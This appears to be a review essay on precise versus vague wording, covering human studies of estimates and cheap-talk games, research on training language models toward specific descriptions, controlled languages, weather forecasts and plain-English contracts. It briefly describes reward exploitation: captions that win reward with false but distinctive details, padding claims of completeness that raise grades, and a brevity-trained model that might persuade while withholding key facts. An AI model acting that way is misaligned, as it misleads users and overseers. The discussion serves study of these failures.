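People may not want a coarse answer even when they find it easy to use. In three studies in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995), participants ranked estimates of uncertain quantities in order of preference. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) gives more detail on one of the questions, which was how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. Participants learned that the answer was 159 and then chose between the estimates "140–150" and "50–300". About 90% preferred "140–150", even though only "50–300" includes 159.

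Yaniv and Foster explain such choices as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. Let t be the true answer, m the middle of the estimated range and g its width. They measure inaccuracy by |t − m| / g, which is the size of the error relative to the precision the speaker claimed. When the true answer is 159, this is 14/10 = 1.4 for "140–150" and 16/250 = 0.06 for "50–300". They model the recipient's dissatisfaction as the sum of two parts, one that grows with this ratio and one that grows with g. Widening a range reduces the first part and increases the second. The ratio also explains why people might forgive "120–140" more readily than "130–132". The midpoints of the two ranges miss 159 by similar amounts, but the ratios are about 1.5 and 14.

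The preference for the wrong range makes some sense. The middle of "140–150" is 14 away from the truth and the middle of "50–300" is 16 away, so anyone who needed a single figure would do slightly better with the wrong range. But the wrong range is worse for someone who needs a safe limit. An organiser who relied on it and printed 150 name cards, one for each country, would be nine short, whereas with "50–300" she would have looked up the number.

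The participants also knew the truth, so they were judging the estimates rather than relying on them. People who can't tell that a narrow answer is wrong may favour narrow answers even more strongly.

Speakers seem to anticipate this preference. Yaniv and Foster gave 42 general-knowledge questions to three groups of 43 or 44 people each. The first group chose how precise to be, as if a friend had asked in casual conversation. The second gave ranges that they were 95% sure contained the truth, and the third gave a best guess with a margin of error. The groups' ranges contained the right answer 55%, 43% and 45% of the time, respectively. Asking for 95% confidence didn't make people give reliably wider ranges than the other methods. To be right 95% of the time, a typical person in the second group would have had to make every range 17 times as wide.

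The ranges were still informative because people gave wider ones when their errors were larger, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.82 across the three groups. Someone who asks for a date and hears "the 1920s" can reasonably expect an error of up to a decade or two, but shouldn't treat 1920 and 1930 as limits.

Yaniv and Foster suggest that timing encourages speakers to give answers that are too narrow. A listener can appreciate an informative answer at once, but may not find out until later whether it was accurate. The pairwise choices that developers use to train language models usually have the same bias.

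Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) found that people answering from memory give less precise answers to balance accuracy against informativeness. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that this balance often fails when people know little, because any answer they could be confident of would be too vague to be worth giving. Participants often gave a more precise answer than their confidence justified, though some answered "don't know" when that was allowed. Forbidding people to abstain may therefore produce false precision as well as useful guesses.

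People don't always want the narrowest answer. In *The appeal of vague financial forecasts*, Du, Budescu and colleagues (2011) found in three experiments that investors liked slightly imprecise forecasts best, and liked forecasts less as the range widened further. Investors apparently wanted forecasts to be as precise as the available information justified, but no more. These experiments are probably a better guide to tolerance for coarse answers than the UN question, in which one of the two ranges was absurdly wide. Like Yaniv and Foster's rankings, they measure preference. The "vague" forecasts were ranges with stated limits, so the experiments provide little evidence about words like "around".

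### When a range helps people perform better

Mishra, Mishra and Shiv (2010) argue in *In Praise of Vagueness* that vague information can help people perform better, even though people tend to choose precise information because it makes them feel secure. They tested this with tasks involving mental acuity, physical strength and weight loss. In one comparison, some people read that a product contained 1 gram of cocoa and others read that it contained between 0.5 and 1.5 grams. They argue that a range helps because people can interpret it in whatever way suits them. Someone who hopes for a good result can focus on the favourable end, expect to do well, and do better because of that expectation.

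Green and van Deemter were referring to this study when they objected that exact ranges are coarse rather than vague. The study doesn't show whether "about 1 gram" would have worked as well, better, or not at all.

The objection is more to the name of the effect than to its existence. People did better because they could interpret the information optimistically, which may be harmless before a strength test but could be dangerous when the figure is a dose or a debt. The outcome measured was people's performance, not their understanding. If this explanation is right, a reader who interpreted the range neutrally would gain little from it.

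### Words and numbers for probabilities

A writer can describe a chance as "20%" or as "fairly unlikely", a phrase that does have borderline cases. Green and van Deemter describe an experiment by Bisantz, Marsiglio and Munch in which people traded simulated stocks over three days, using constantly updated information about how likely each stock was to be profitable. The information was sometimes given in words like "fairly unlikely", and the experimenters found no effect of this vagueness. That is modest evidence that people can tolerate verbal probabilities when making decisions, but it doesn't show which form they would have preferred.

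Another option is to give both a figure and a word. Peters and colleagues had people rate hospitals from figures on quality of care, and sometimes added labels such as "poor", "fair" and "good". The labels had benefits, but they weren't vague, because a chart marked exactly where each one began and ended, with "fair" covering 60% to 70%. Green and van Deemter (2012), in *Vagueness in referring expressions of quantity*, add that the benefits might have come from giving people more information. That seems likely. A reader who has never compared hospitals doesn't know whether 65% is good, and a one-word label can tell them without removing the figure.

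People who want to influence a reader also have reason to prefer words to numbers. Two experiments compared people who had an incentive to persuade with people who didn't. In one, members of the public told others how likely an event was, such as drawing a red ball from a box. In the other, academic researchers reported findings to policymakers. Those with the incentive were 25 to 29 percentage points more likely to use words instead of numbers, and they slanted their words more than their numbers. They also succeeded in influencing the recipients. A reader who accepts "a fairly large effect" without asking for the figure may therefore be accepting a description that is slanted as well as imprecise.

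### Trust and shared goals in communication games

Economists study such motives with games in which one player knows something and another has to act on it. In the simplest case, all the players want the same result. Lim and Wu (2023), in *Vague language and context dependence*, used this case to study words whose limits shift with a context that the words don't mention. They call this "literal vagueness", a looser sense of vagueness than the strict one, because the limits can be sharp once the context is known.

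In their game, Alice and Bob each see a different random number between 0 and 100. Alice tells Bob whether hers is "high" or "low". Bob then tells Charlie whether his own number is "high" or "low", and Charlie has to say whether the two numbers add up to more than 100. All three earn money if Charlie is right. If Bob always draws the line at 50, Charlie can be right 75% of the time. Bob does better by moving the line to 25 when Alice says "high", since any number above that will probably bring the total over 100, and to 75 when she says "low". Charlie can then be right 87.5% of the time without hearing anything from Alice.

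Students in Hong Kong played this game in fixed groups of three for 21 rounds. Charlie was right 84% of the time, and 82% when he could also hear Alice. So Bobs generally learned to shift the meaning of "high", and Charlies learned to act on it. Lim and Wu also ran a version in which Bob told Charlie what to do by saying "Take UP" or "Take DOWN". Charlie was right 86% of the time in that version, which isn't reliably different from 84%, so shifting meanings had no measurable advantage or disadvantage compared with explicit instructions.

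A harder version gave Charlie a third choice, for totals between 80 and 120. When he couldn't hear Alice, he was right only 54% of the time, about what a fixed line at 50 should achieve and well below the possible 63.5%. One reason is that Charlie often chose the middle option, which the best strategy never uses. Bob also shifted his use of "high" less consistently in this version. People seem to cope with context-dependent wording when the situation is simple, but less well when there is more to work out. The game measured successful coordination, and Bob could never state his number, so the results can't show whether Charlie would have preferred "37" to "low".

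Trust is a bigger problem when the players' interests differ. In a 2011 experiment, 42 students at Clemson University played a game in pairs of roles, sender and receiver. The sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent a message about it, and the receiver then chose a number. The receiver earned most by choosing the true number, while the sender earned most if the receiver chose a higher one. In some rounds the sender could name only a single number, truthfully or not. In others the sender could also say "1, 2 or 3", "2, 3 or 4" or "3, 4 or 5".

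If all the players had cared only about money and reasoned perfectly, the messages would have carried no information in either version. In practice, communication improved when ranges were available. Senders were more accurate, with the average distance between the true number and the message falling from 1.52 to 1.22. Receivers also trusted them more, and the average distance between the message and the receiver's choice fell from 1.30 to 0.98.

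Ranges helped partly because they gave senders an alternative to lying. When senders could only name single numbers, about half of their messages were "5" and only 15% of all messages were true. When they could use ranges, they did so 45% of the time, and 57% of those ranges were true. A sender who saw a 1 could say "1, 2 or 3", which is true but still encourages a higher choice. The single numbers also included fewer exaggerations, which made the higher ones more reliable.

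The increase in trust is harder to interpret as a benefit. In a statistical model of the players' reasoning, most of the increase came from the extra messages making the game more complicated, so that receivers thought less carefully about the sender's motives. A smaller part came from senders' honesty. The experiment also supports allowing coarse messages but not vague ones, because "1, 2 or 3" is an exact range.

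*Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* compares free-text messages with numeric ones in a similar game and finds that free text made the outcome more efficient, with senders gaining more than receivers. Players still exaggerated in free text. Text differs from a number in many ways (it lets senders explain or reassure, for example), so we can't attribute the improvement to imprecision.

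Sometimes a group benefits because people understand the same message differently. If a radio station announces that the northern road is empty, every driver may take it, whereas a looser report might split the traffic. *Vagueness, Ambiguity, and the Cost of Mutual Understanding* describes an experiment based on this idea, in which people communicated vaguely more often when it helped the group. The experiment measured how often people used vague messages, and its result has little relevance to a single reader with a question, who has no reason to want an answer that others would read differently.

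The findings on trust reverse when speakers can't lie. In *Spin Doctors*, Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) ran a game in which senders could disclose what they knew, exactly or vaguely, or say nothing. Senders with bad news used vague messages to fool receivers who didn't think about why the message was vague. Requiring exact disclosure made messages easier to interpret and conveyed more information overall. Removing ranges made communication worse at Clemson because senders without them often lied, whereas senders in this game who could no longer be vague had to tell the exact truth or say nothing.

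## Training models toward specific and unambiguous wording

A model trained or adjusted to be more specific usually stays fluent if the pressure is moderate, but its text tends to get longer unless something discourages length. Strong pressure can ruin the text, more because of how specificity is scored than because specific language is unnatural. Developers need a program to score it, and text that no reader would want can earn a high score. Researchers have scored how rare the words are, how well a simulated listener understands the text, and whether a sentence can stand alone. Most of them studied image descriptions, where it is easy to check whether a listener has understood, so the evidence is stronger for descriptions that pick out an object than for answers to questions.

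### Weighing fluency against identification

Andreas and Klein (2016) ran an early test of the trade-off in *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers*. They used a game in which a system describes one of two cartoon scenes, the target, and a person has to identify it. In one pair, "the owl is wearing a hat" is true of the target but doesn't help much. "The owl is sitting in the tree" identifies the target because only that scene has a tree.

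The system had two parts. A captioning model had learned from ordinary captions how people describe a scene on its own, and a listener model estimated which of the two scenes a description fitted. The system drew candidate descriptions from the captioning model and chose the one with the highest score:

score = S^λ × L^(1−λ)

S is the probability that the captioning model would write the description, and L is the probability that the listener model would use it to pick the right scene. The weight λ ranges from 0, where only identification (L) counts, to 1, where only naturalness (S) counts. The next table uses invented probabilities to show how the choice of description changes with λ.

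| Candidate | S | L | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.02 | Score at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural but generic | 10⁻³ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 | **0.022** |
| Natural and specific | 10⁻⁶ | 0.90 | 0.90 | **0.68** | 0.00095 |
| Specific but odd | 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.99 | **0.99** | 0.47 | 0.00000001 |

A tiny weight on naturalness is enough to reject the odd-sounding sentence, because the probabilities of sentences differ by many powers of ten, while the listener's probabilities here differ by at most a factor of two. Too large a weight selects the generic sentence.

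Andreas and Klein asked people to play the game and to rate the fluency of isolated sentences from 1 to 5. At λ = 0, the descriptions identified the target most often but read less naturally. At λ = 0.02, average fluency was 4.8, the same as for the captioning model alone, with little loss of accuracy. With this setting, people picked the right new scene 81% of the time, compared with 64% for the captioning model alone and 69% for an earlier method that trained a model to write contrasting descriptions. When the scenes differed by only one object, the rates were 68%, 53% and 58%.

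Higher values of λ made the captions more generic. For one target, the system wrote "a hamburger on the ground" at λ = 0, "mike is holding the burger" at 0.1 and "the airplane is in the sky" at 0.2.

Specificity therefore reduced fluency very little, but the design protected fluency in a way that later methods don't. Even at λ = 0, the system could only choose among sentences that the captioning model had produced. Andreas and Klein warned that optimising an imperfect listener model could lead to sentences that get the right response but look nothing like human language. Choosing among candidates also takes a lot of computation. On the development scenes, accuracy was 66% with one candidate, 83% with 100 and 85% with 1,000.

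### Rare words in a chatbot

Casual conversation has no target to identify, so making a chatbot more specific requires some other score. *What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) used the rarity of words. A word's rarity is log(R/c), rescaled to run from 0 to 1, where R is the number of responses in the training conversations and c is the number that contain the word. When the chatbot chose its next word, it added each candidate's rarity, multiplied by a weight, to that candidate's score. A positive weight made rare words more likely, and a negative weight did the reverse.

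More than 100 people chatted with each version for six turns and then rated it from 1 to 4. Each score below is uncertain by about 0.1.

| Weight on rarity | Average rarity | Enjoyable | Interesting | Fluent | Makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.11 | 2.41 | 2.35 | 3.19 | 3.28 |
| −4 | 0.15 | 2.76 | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| 0 | 0.18 | 2.82 | 2.84 | 3.53 | 3.58 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 2.96 | 2.94 | 3.45 | 3.54 |
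| 6 | 0.25 | 2.91 | 2.93 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 2.39 | 2.49 | 2.54 | 2.87 |

A moderate weight made the chatbot slightly more enjoyable and slightly less fluent, though both differences are close to the margin of error. The best setting, 4, matched the average rarity in conversations between people (0.21). So the experiment is better evidence for correcting a chatbot that is too generic than for making one more specific than a person.

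See and colleagues then showed people pairs of conversations and asked which speaker was more interesting. The chatbot with a weight of 4 won 75.5% of its comparisons against the one with a weight of 0, and the chatbot with a weight of 6 won 84.1%. "More information" was the top reason in both cases. The margins were large even though the versions had received nearly the same ratings for interest, so asking people to choose between two texts can reveal a preference that separate ratings miss. It can also hide flaws, since the chatbot with a weight of 6 won more often but was less fluent and less sensible than the one with a weight of 4.

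The collapse at a weight of 8 happens because the score rewards rare words, which don't necessarily make a reply more specific. When a user wrote that they were studying law, the unweighted chatbot replied, "That sounds like a lot of fun!" A weight of 3 added the sensible question "How long have you been studying?" Weights of 7 and 10 produced replies full of rare words that told the user almost nothing. The first was "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test", and the second was a jumble of strings from several languages.

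See and colleagues avoided the collapse by labelling each training response with the average rarity of its words and training the chatbot to write at a requested level, so it learned only levels that people use. At the highest level, its words were about as rare as with a weight of 6, and people gave it 3.41 for fluency and 3.51 for making sense. But the share of its replies containing a question fell from 49% at the lowest level to 9% at the highest, presumably because questions consist mostly of common words. People also enjoyed the lowest level about as much as any of the higher ones, so it isn't clear that specificity made these chatbots pleasant to talk to.

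The chatbots were small networks that often repeated themselves and said things like "I like all kinds of music". Current models need such a correction less, but training them too hard toward a crude score is still a risk.

### Captions that have to identify an image

Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, trained the captioning model itself, instead of choosing among its sentences. The model writes a caption for an image, and CLIP, a separate model that scores how well a text matches an image, compares the caption with that image and 99 others. If m(i) is the match between the caption and image i, the reward is

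R = log( e^m(target) / Σ e^m(i) ),

where the sum runs over all 100 images. This is the log of the probability that CLIP assigns to the right image. The training needs no captions by people, and CLIP itself doesn't change.

Dessì and colleagues tested whether the captions helped people, not just CLIP, by asking participants to find the target among ten similar images. Participants succeeded 36.2% of the time with captions from the original model, 47.6% with captions from the trained model and 42.8% with human-written captions. The human-written captions came from web pages, where many made sense only next to other text. One read "digital art selected for the #". The original model had learned this style so well that it produced the same caption word for word, while the trained model wrote "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars".

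Training lowered the captions' scores on CIDEr, a common automatic measure of similarity to human captions, from 87 to 55 on images from the collection that the model had learned from, even though these captions helped people most. On a different collection, with plainer human captions, the same training raised CIDEr from 37 to 53. The first drop therefore measured a departure from one collection's style. Any evaluation that uses vague human writing as its standard will give more precise writing a lower score.

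A caption can also identify an image without describing it correctly. One of the trained model's captions wrongly called a cartoon figure a bird, but people could still find the picture because the caption mentioned a pink nose. The reward has no term for truth, so it doesn't penalize a false detail if the caption still identifies the right image. That may be tolerable in a guessing game, but an assistant trained this way could learn to give details that sound distinctive whether or not they are true.

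### Costs that come from the score

Rewards of this kind remain in use. *Re³Cap* (2026) compares its method with one reward based on CLIP's score for how well the image and text match, and another based on how closely the images a caption retrieves resemble the original. Long captions are harder to score this way. *SC-Captioner* (2025) tried the method of Dessì and colleagues on detailed captions and got unsatisfactory results, perhaps because CLIP is poor at telling very long captions apart. According to Dessì and colleagues, CLIP can't process more than 75 tokens (words or parts of words). Any detail past that limit can't earn a reward, even if it would be useful to a reader.

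Newer systems often have a large model grade the caption instead. A single grade for the whole caption can push the captioning model towards including less detail. A caption that mentions only a dog has fewer details to get wrong than one that also names its breed and the colour of its collar. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) found that, during training, a single overall score quickly reduced invented details but greatly increased omissions. Comparing captions claim by claim kept them longer, and let the researchers choose whether the reward favoured covering more facts or making fewer errors.

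A single grade doesn't always do harm. In *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one grade per caption raised F1, which combines the accuracy of the claims with their coverage of the video, from 34.7 to 37.4. Scoring individual claims worked better, and the paper concludes that training should target accuracy and coverage separately. *ClaimDiff-RL* found the most damage when the grader had no reference caption, which may partly explain why the two papers' results differ. In both papers, the single grade doesn't distinguish missing details from wrong ones, so training can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other.

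*VCap* (2026) adds a separate score for writing quality, which covers fluency, coherence and conciseness. It also penalises remarks such as "all elements have been described", because a claim of completeness could otherwise raise a caption's grade while adding length but no information. Readers who disliked this padding would not be objecting to explicitness, but researchers who only compared captions from before and after training could easily conclude that they were.

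### How many words it takes to be understood

Training a model for success can make it use more words, even with a sensible score. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (Wright and Suhr, 2026), a model described an object in a photograph. People heard a synthetic voice read the description and clicked on the object they thought it described.

Several versions of the model learned from different rewards. Some rewards came from a listener model that pointed to an object, and others came from a model trained on eye-tracking recordings to predict where a person would look after each word. The second kind can reward individual words that help a listener find the object, as well as the final result.

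| What the training rewarded | Objects found | Words | Seconds to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 75.2% | 15.4 | 8.2 |
| Listener model points to the object at the end | 86.0% | 18.1 | 8.8 |
| Listener model points to the object at any stage | 85.0% | 24.4 | 11.3 |
| Predicted gaze reaches the object at any stage | 80.0% | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| Each word moves predicted gaze closer | 75.5% | 4.0 | 5.1 |
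| Descriptions written by people | 92.5% | 3.4 | 3.9 |

The abstract reports the fall to 4.0 words alongside the rise to 80.0%, but the two figures come from different models, and no trained model reached both. The model that averaged 4.0 words was about as successful as the original model, and the most successful model wrote longer descriptions than the original.

Rewarding success alone raised the success rate by 10.8 percentage points and added fewer than three words. Human descriptions were still more successful and less than a fifth as long, so precision doesn't require long descriptions in this task. In a sample of 50 descriptions, Wright and Suhr counted an average of 13.4 unnecessary words for the original model, 15.0 after training on success, and 3.3 after training the model to make each word move the gaze closer.

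In one example, a person described a target as "bowl on bottom left". The wordiest model used two sentences to describe the bowl's size, colour and contents and mention the red box around it. That box marks the target only in the speaker's copy of the photograph, so mentioning it doesn't help a listener. The model trained to move the gaze closer with each word wrote only "Bottom-left", which leaves out the kind of object to look for. In general, training on gaze removed redundant words but also made ambiguous descriptions more common.

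Another version shows the danger of relying on a machine as the listener. It was rewarded only for the words up to the listener model's first correct guess, and it learned to write two-word descriptions. On a measure that combines success with brevity, it scored higher than the original model when another machine was the listener, but lower with human listeners, who found the object only 66.8% of the time. The two-word descriptions may have worked for the machine because it had learned the same associations.

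Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, penalized length directly. In each of 20 rounds, their model described one of four images to a partner, so each image came up five times. In training, it wrote four messages for the same image, and a simulated listener made a guess from each. The training pairs ranked the shortest message that led to a correct guess above every longer message and every message that failed.

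With human partners, messages about photographs became 41% shorter over a game, while success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, abstract shapes that have no usual names, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. The training used no example conversations between people.

The model had to be rewarded for both success and brevity. A model trained only on success was more accurate, but its messages were much longer and grew by another 7% over the game. When a model was trained only on brevity, a machine listener could do little better than guess. People also responded faster to the model trained on both than to the one trained only on success when an image came up for the last time. A developer who wants precise, short answers is therefore probably safer rewarding the shortest answer that works than rewarding precision alone.

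The shorter wording relied on shared history. Vaduguru and colleagues give the example of directing a visitor to "the eighth floor patio of the computer science building" the first time and to "the patio" the next. The short version is just as specific for that visitor, but it could mean any patio to someone else. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, taught language models to form such shorthand by training them on natural human conversations, and the skill carried over to reference games that weren't in the training.

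How well a length penalty works depends on how success is defined. Brevity suits a guessing game because the listener only has to identify the image the speaker means. People who ask an assistant for advice usually want more than that. Vaduguru and colleagues warn that a model trained to persuade in few words could recommend a product while withholding something important about it.

### Sentences that stand alone

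When a reader and writer have no shared history, the text has to supply the missing context. Choi and colleagues measured how much length this adds when people or models rewrite Wikipedia sentences to stand alone. On average, people's rewrites were 23% to 24% longer than the originals, and the best model's were 12% to 13% longer. These averages include sentences that needed no change.

Two of the researchers judged 100 pairs of rewrites, one by the model and one by a person. They considered 88% of the model's sentences fluent, compared with 84.5% of the human ones. But they considered only 67.5% of the model's sentences complete and correct, compared with 78.5% of the human ones. The model changed less, which may explain both results. The difference in fluency is too small to show that thorough rewriting makes a sentence clumsy, and people's preferences are better evidence on that question.

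Choi and colleagues asked raters to imagine typing each of 150 factual questions into a phone, then to compare different presentations of the same answer. The raters preferred the rewritten sentence 730 times and the original 426 times, with no preference in 364 cases. They also preferred the rewritten sentence to the whole paragraph it came from, by 850 to 456. Since they preferred the rewrite to both a shorter text and a longer one, they weren't simply choosing by length.

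Every question in this test involved a sentence that needed rewriting, which favoured the rewrites, but the results still varied widely between questions. One question was when "The Rising of the Moon" was written. The original sentence described the ballad as in circulation since about 1865, and the rewrite added that it was Irish and about a battle between the United Irishmen and the British Army. Raters tended to prefer the original. The person who typed the question already knew which song they meant, and the battle was irrelevant to the date. For a question about England's World Cup record, however, raters preferred the rewrite, which replaced "the team" with the team's name.

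Extra detail can also make a sentence harder to check. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, studied programs that break an answer into short claims and compare each one with documents. A claim that "Ann Jansson" won a medal may match a document about a different person of the same name, so it helps to add "the Swedish footballer". Adding her date of birth and her club would identify her more precisely, but many documents that confirm the medal don't mention either. Gunjal and Durrett therefore want a rewritten claim to have only one interpretation and, among the versions that do, to be the one that the most documents would support.

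The table compares three ways of rewriting 726 claims about people who share a name with someone else. Accuracy means that the checking program agreed with human judges and relied on a document about the right person. The last two columns come from a manual check of only 25 claims.

| Version of the claim | Words | Accuracy | Still ambiguous | Too much added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.6 | 68.7% | – | – |
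| Cautious rewriting | 9.9 | 73.4% | 76% | 0% |
| Gunjal and Durrett's method | 15.0 | 74.7% | 24% | 24% |
| Simple instruction to add context | 15.6 | 76.2% | 28% | 56% |

Gunjal and Durrett's cautious method raised accuracy by 4.7 percentage points and added about two words per claim, while the simple instruction raised it by 7.5 points and added about eight. The cautious method therefore achieved most of the gain with about a quarter of the extra words, and it added unnecessary facts less often. Even doubling the length of a claim didn't always remove the ambiguity.

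Unnecessary facts matter because a program that rejects a claim doesn't show which part was wrong. For example, "The album was released in 2018" can be rewritten to say that a particular compilation album was released in 2018. If a document confirms the date but doesn't call the album a compilation, the program may reject the whole claim. In a separate test, Gunjal and Durrett found this problem in 1.7% of cautious rewrites and 9.6% of simple ones. These percentages are small, but a biography can contain dozens of claims. Explicitness itself causes the problem, because every added detail must also be verified.

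Later work differs on how much context to add. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) includes instructions for writing a "maximally decontextualized" claim. A model identifies the questions that someone who saw only the claim would have, then answers every one it can from the surrounding text. This suits a program that may compare the claim with any document. The ballad question suggests that it would suit people less well, because they already know some of the context.

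*Improving Zero-shot Sentence Decontextualisation with Content Selection and Planning* (2025) has a model identify the unclear parts of a sentence before rewriting it. The paper scores rewrites from 0 to 1 by how closely the words they add and delete match those in people's rewrites. The two-step method scored 0.48 with a model of 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while a plain instruction scored 0.37 with a model of 70 billion.

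## Writing under strict rules: restricted languages, fixed word meanings and output formats

Training makes a model more likely to choose explicit wording, but a rule can require it in every sentence. Organisations imposed such rules on human writers decades before language models existed. Moderate rules seem to do readers little or no harm, but rules strict enough for a computer to interpret every sentence make prose stiffer and limit what it can express. A fixed output format may also leave a language model too little room to work out its answer.

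### Controlled natural languages

A controlled natural language is a version of an ordinary language with a deliberately restricted vocabulary, grammar or set of word meanings. It keeps enough of the original for ordinary speakers to understand most of it. *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages* (Kuhn, 2015) describes 100 that restrict English. Basic English, from 1930, has 850 root words and only 18 verbs, so "insert" becomes "put in". ASD Simplified Technical English, designed for the aerospace industry, allows each approved word only its approved meaning and forbids clusters of more than three nouns. Attempto Controlled English has a grammar so strict that a program can translate every sentence into formal logic.

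Kuhn scores each language from 1 to 5 on four scales:

- Precision is how far the text alone settles the meaning. It covers ambiguity, vagueness and reliance on context, but not fineness of detail.
- Expressiveness is the range of things that the language can state.
- Naturalness is how close the language comes to ordinary prose. A language scores 4 if its sentences read naturally but longer texts are clumsy and repetitive, and 5 if whole texts flow.
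- Simplicity is how short a complete description of the language could be. It reflects the work of programming a computer to handle the language, not the work of learning it.

| Language | Precision | Expressiveness | Naturalness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| ASD Simplified Technical English | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| US air traffic control phrases | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
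| Attempto Controlled English | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Formalized-English | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Sowa's syllogisms | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Propositional logic | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Among the 100 languages, precision correlates negatively with naturalness (−0.67) and expressiveness (−0.66). No language that scores 3 or more for precision has full expressiveness, and none that scores 5 for precision has full naturalness. But more than 30 languages, including Basic English and Simplified Technical English, score 2 for precision and 5 for both naturalness and expressiveness. The first step towards precision therefore seems to sacrifice little naturalness or expressiveness, although five-level scales can miss small losses.

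The correlations may also exaggerate how much a language must lose to be precise. Languages meant to represent logic average 4.4 for precision and 2.3 for expressiveness, while those meant to help people understand each other average 2.0 and 4.3. Someone designing a language for a logic program has less reason to care whether long texts flow, so part of the pattern reflects what the designers wanted.

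Formalized-English shows how high precision can make a sentence harder to read. In Kuhn's example, the restricted version of "At least 93% of healthy birds can fly" begins "At least 93% of [bird with chrc a good health]" and ends "can be agent of a flight", where "chrc" stands for "characteristic". The brackets and labels allow a program to work out how the parts fit together, but most readers would find them tiresome. Attempto is closer to ordinary English. It uses "A customer owns a card that is invalid or that is damaged" where most people would write "A customer has an invalid or damaged card". The repetition makes it clear that the card is damaged and not the customer, but several pages in this style would be tedious to read.

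A very precise language can stay natural if it covers very little. Sowa's syllogisms, a language with only a handful of sentence patterns, includes ordinary sentences such as "Every cat is an animal." None of its patterns can relate one thing to another, so it cannot express that a cat chased a mouse.

A strict rule can also lengthen a text without making it more precise. Kuhn gives E-Prime, which is English without the verb "to be", the same precision score as ordinary English. In one of Kuhn's examples, the seven-word sentence "We do this because it is right" becomes a 19-word sentence about a desire "to minimize the discrepancies between our actions and our stated 'ideals'", which arguably makes a different claim.

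Kuhn also reports two studies which found that the predecessor of Simplified Technical English significantly improved comprehension, especially of complex texts and among non-native speakers. Other studies found improvements that were not statistically significant. These studies measured comprehension, so they don't show whether people enjoyed the texts.

Much of the burden of a restricted language falls on the writer. In 1971 the machinery maker Caterpillar introduced a language of about 800 to 1,000 words for its service manuals, with one definition for each word. Many of the definitions were broad, so mechanics still had to work out from context what a word meant. Caterpillar dropped the language in 1982, partly because it couldn't enforce the rules. The replacement needed about 70,000 terms to give each one a narrow meaning, and it includes software that checks whether writers follow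 the rules.

### Fixed meanings in weather forecasts

Weather forecasters usually use phrases such as "by evening" or "after midnight" instead of clock times. Reiter, Sripada and colleagues (2005), in *Choosing Words in Computer-Generated Weather Forecasts*, studied how forecasters put numerical data into words and found that they favoured different near-synonyms and meant different things by the same word. Reiter and Sripada (2002), in *Human Variation and Lexical Choice*, had already argued that people who share a language probably attach slightly different meanings to its words. Van Deemter's story of the witness and the Emperor illustrates the same problem. In a forecast, someone who misreads a time phrase might plan to unload a supply boat at 2100, when conditions are bad.

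Reiter and colleagues built a program, SumTime-Mousam, that uses consistent rules to turn weather data into words. It avoids words that only a few forecasters used and words that people interpreted differently. Some phrases were fairly safe to use. For example, almost everyone agreed that "by midnight" meant 0000, according to *Choosing Words to Clearly Describe Data*, Arria's first-person account of the work.

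In an evaluation, forecast users preferred the program's texts to those written by human forecasters, which Reiter and colleagues attribute partly to better word choice. The evaluation compared whole texts, so it can't show how much of the preference came from consistent word meanings, but it suggests that consistency didn't put readers off.

This kind of precision need not add length or detail, because the reader still sees ordinary phrases. Only the rule that connects the phrases to the data changes. That rule also has to match what readers already assume. A program that always used "evening" for three in the afternoon would be consistent but would mislead nearly everyone.

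The program gives up some variety in wording. In *On modeling vagueness and uncertainty in data-to-text systems through fuzzy sets*, Ramos-Soto and Pereira-Fariña (2017) argue that fixed definitions also lose something more important, the vagueness that is part of what phrases like "in the morning" mean. If a program defines that phrase as 8:00 to 11:30, then 11:31 is no longer morning, which isn't how people use it. They argue that research can't uncover the true limits of such words, because vagueness is part of their meaning. They also point out that finding workable limits takes a lot of time. For SumTime-Mousam, the researchers analysed 1,045 human forecasts.

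They still accept that fixed definitions have produced excellent results. Their objection is stronger as a point about meaning than as a claim that fixed definitions cause readers problems, because an artificial limit matters only for times close to it.

### Contracts in plain English

Contracts are a harder test because people often defend difficult legal language as necessary for precision. In a 2022 study of about 10 million words, Eric Martínez, Francis Mollica and Edward Gibson compared contracts with nine other kinds of English. According to the abstract reprinted by beSpacific, contracts had startlingly high proportions of rare jargon, passive verbs and center-embedded clauses.

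A center-embedded clause interrupts the sentence around it. In "The tenant, meaning any person whom Schedule A lists as an occupant, shall pay the rent monthly", the reader has to remember "the tenant" until reaching the verb. Putting the definition in its own sentence removes the interruption without changing the meaning.

The three researchers then tested contract extracts on lawyers as well as laypeople. MIT News' *Even lawyers don’t like legalese* gives these approximate figures for how much people remembered:

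| Readers | Traditional version | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 38% | 45–50% |
| Lawyers | 45% | More than 50% |

With the plain version, laypeople remembered at least as much as lawyers did with the traditional one.

Another group of more than 100 lawyers rated the extracts. They judged the plain versions, which had improved recall, to be of higher quality and just as enforceable, and thought clients would be more likely to agree to them. They also said they would be more likely to hire the person who wrote them.

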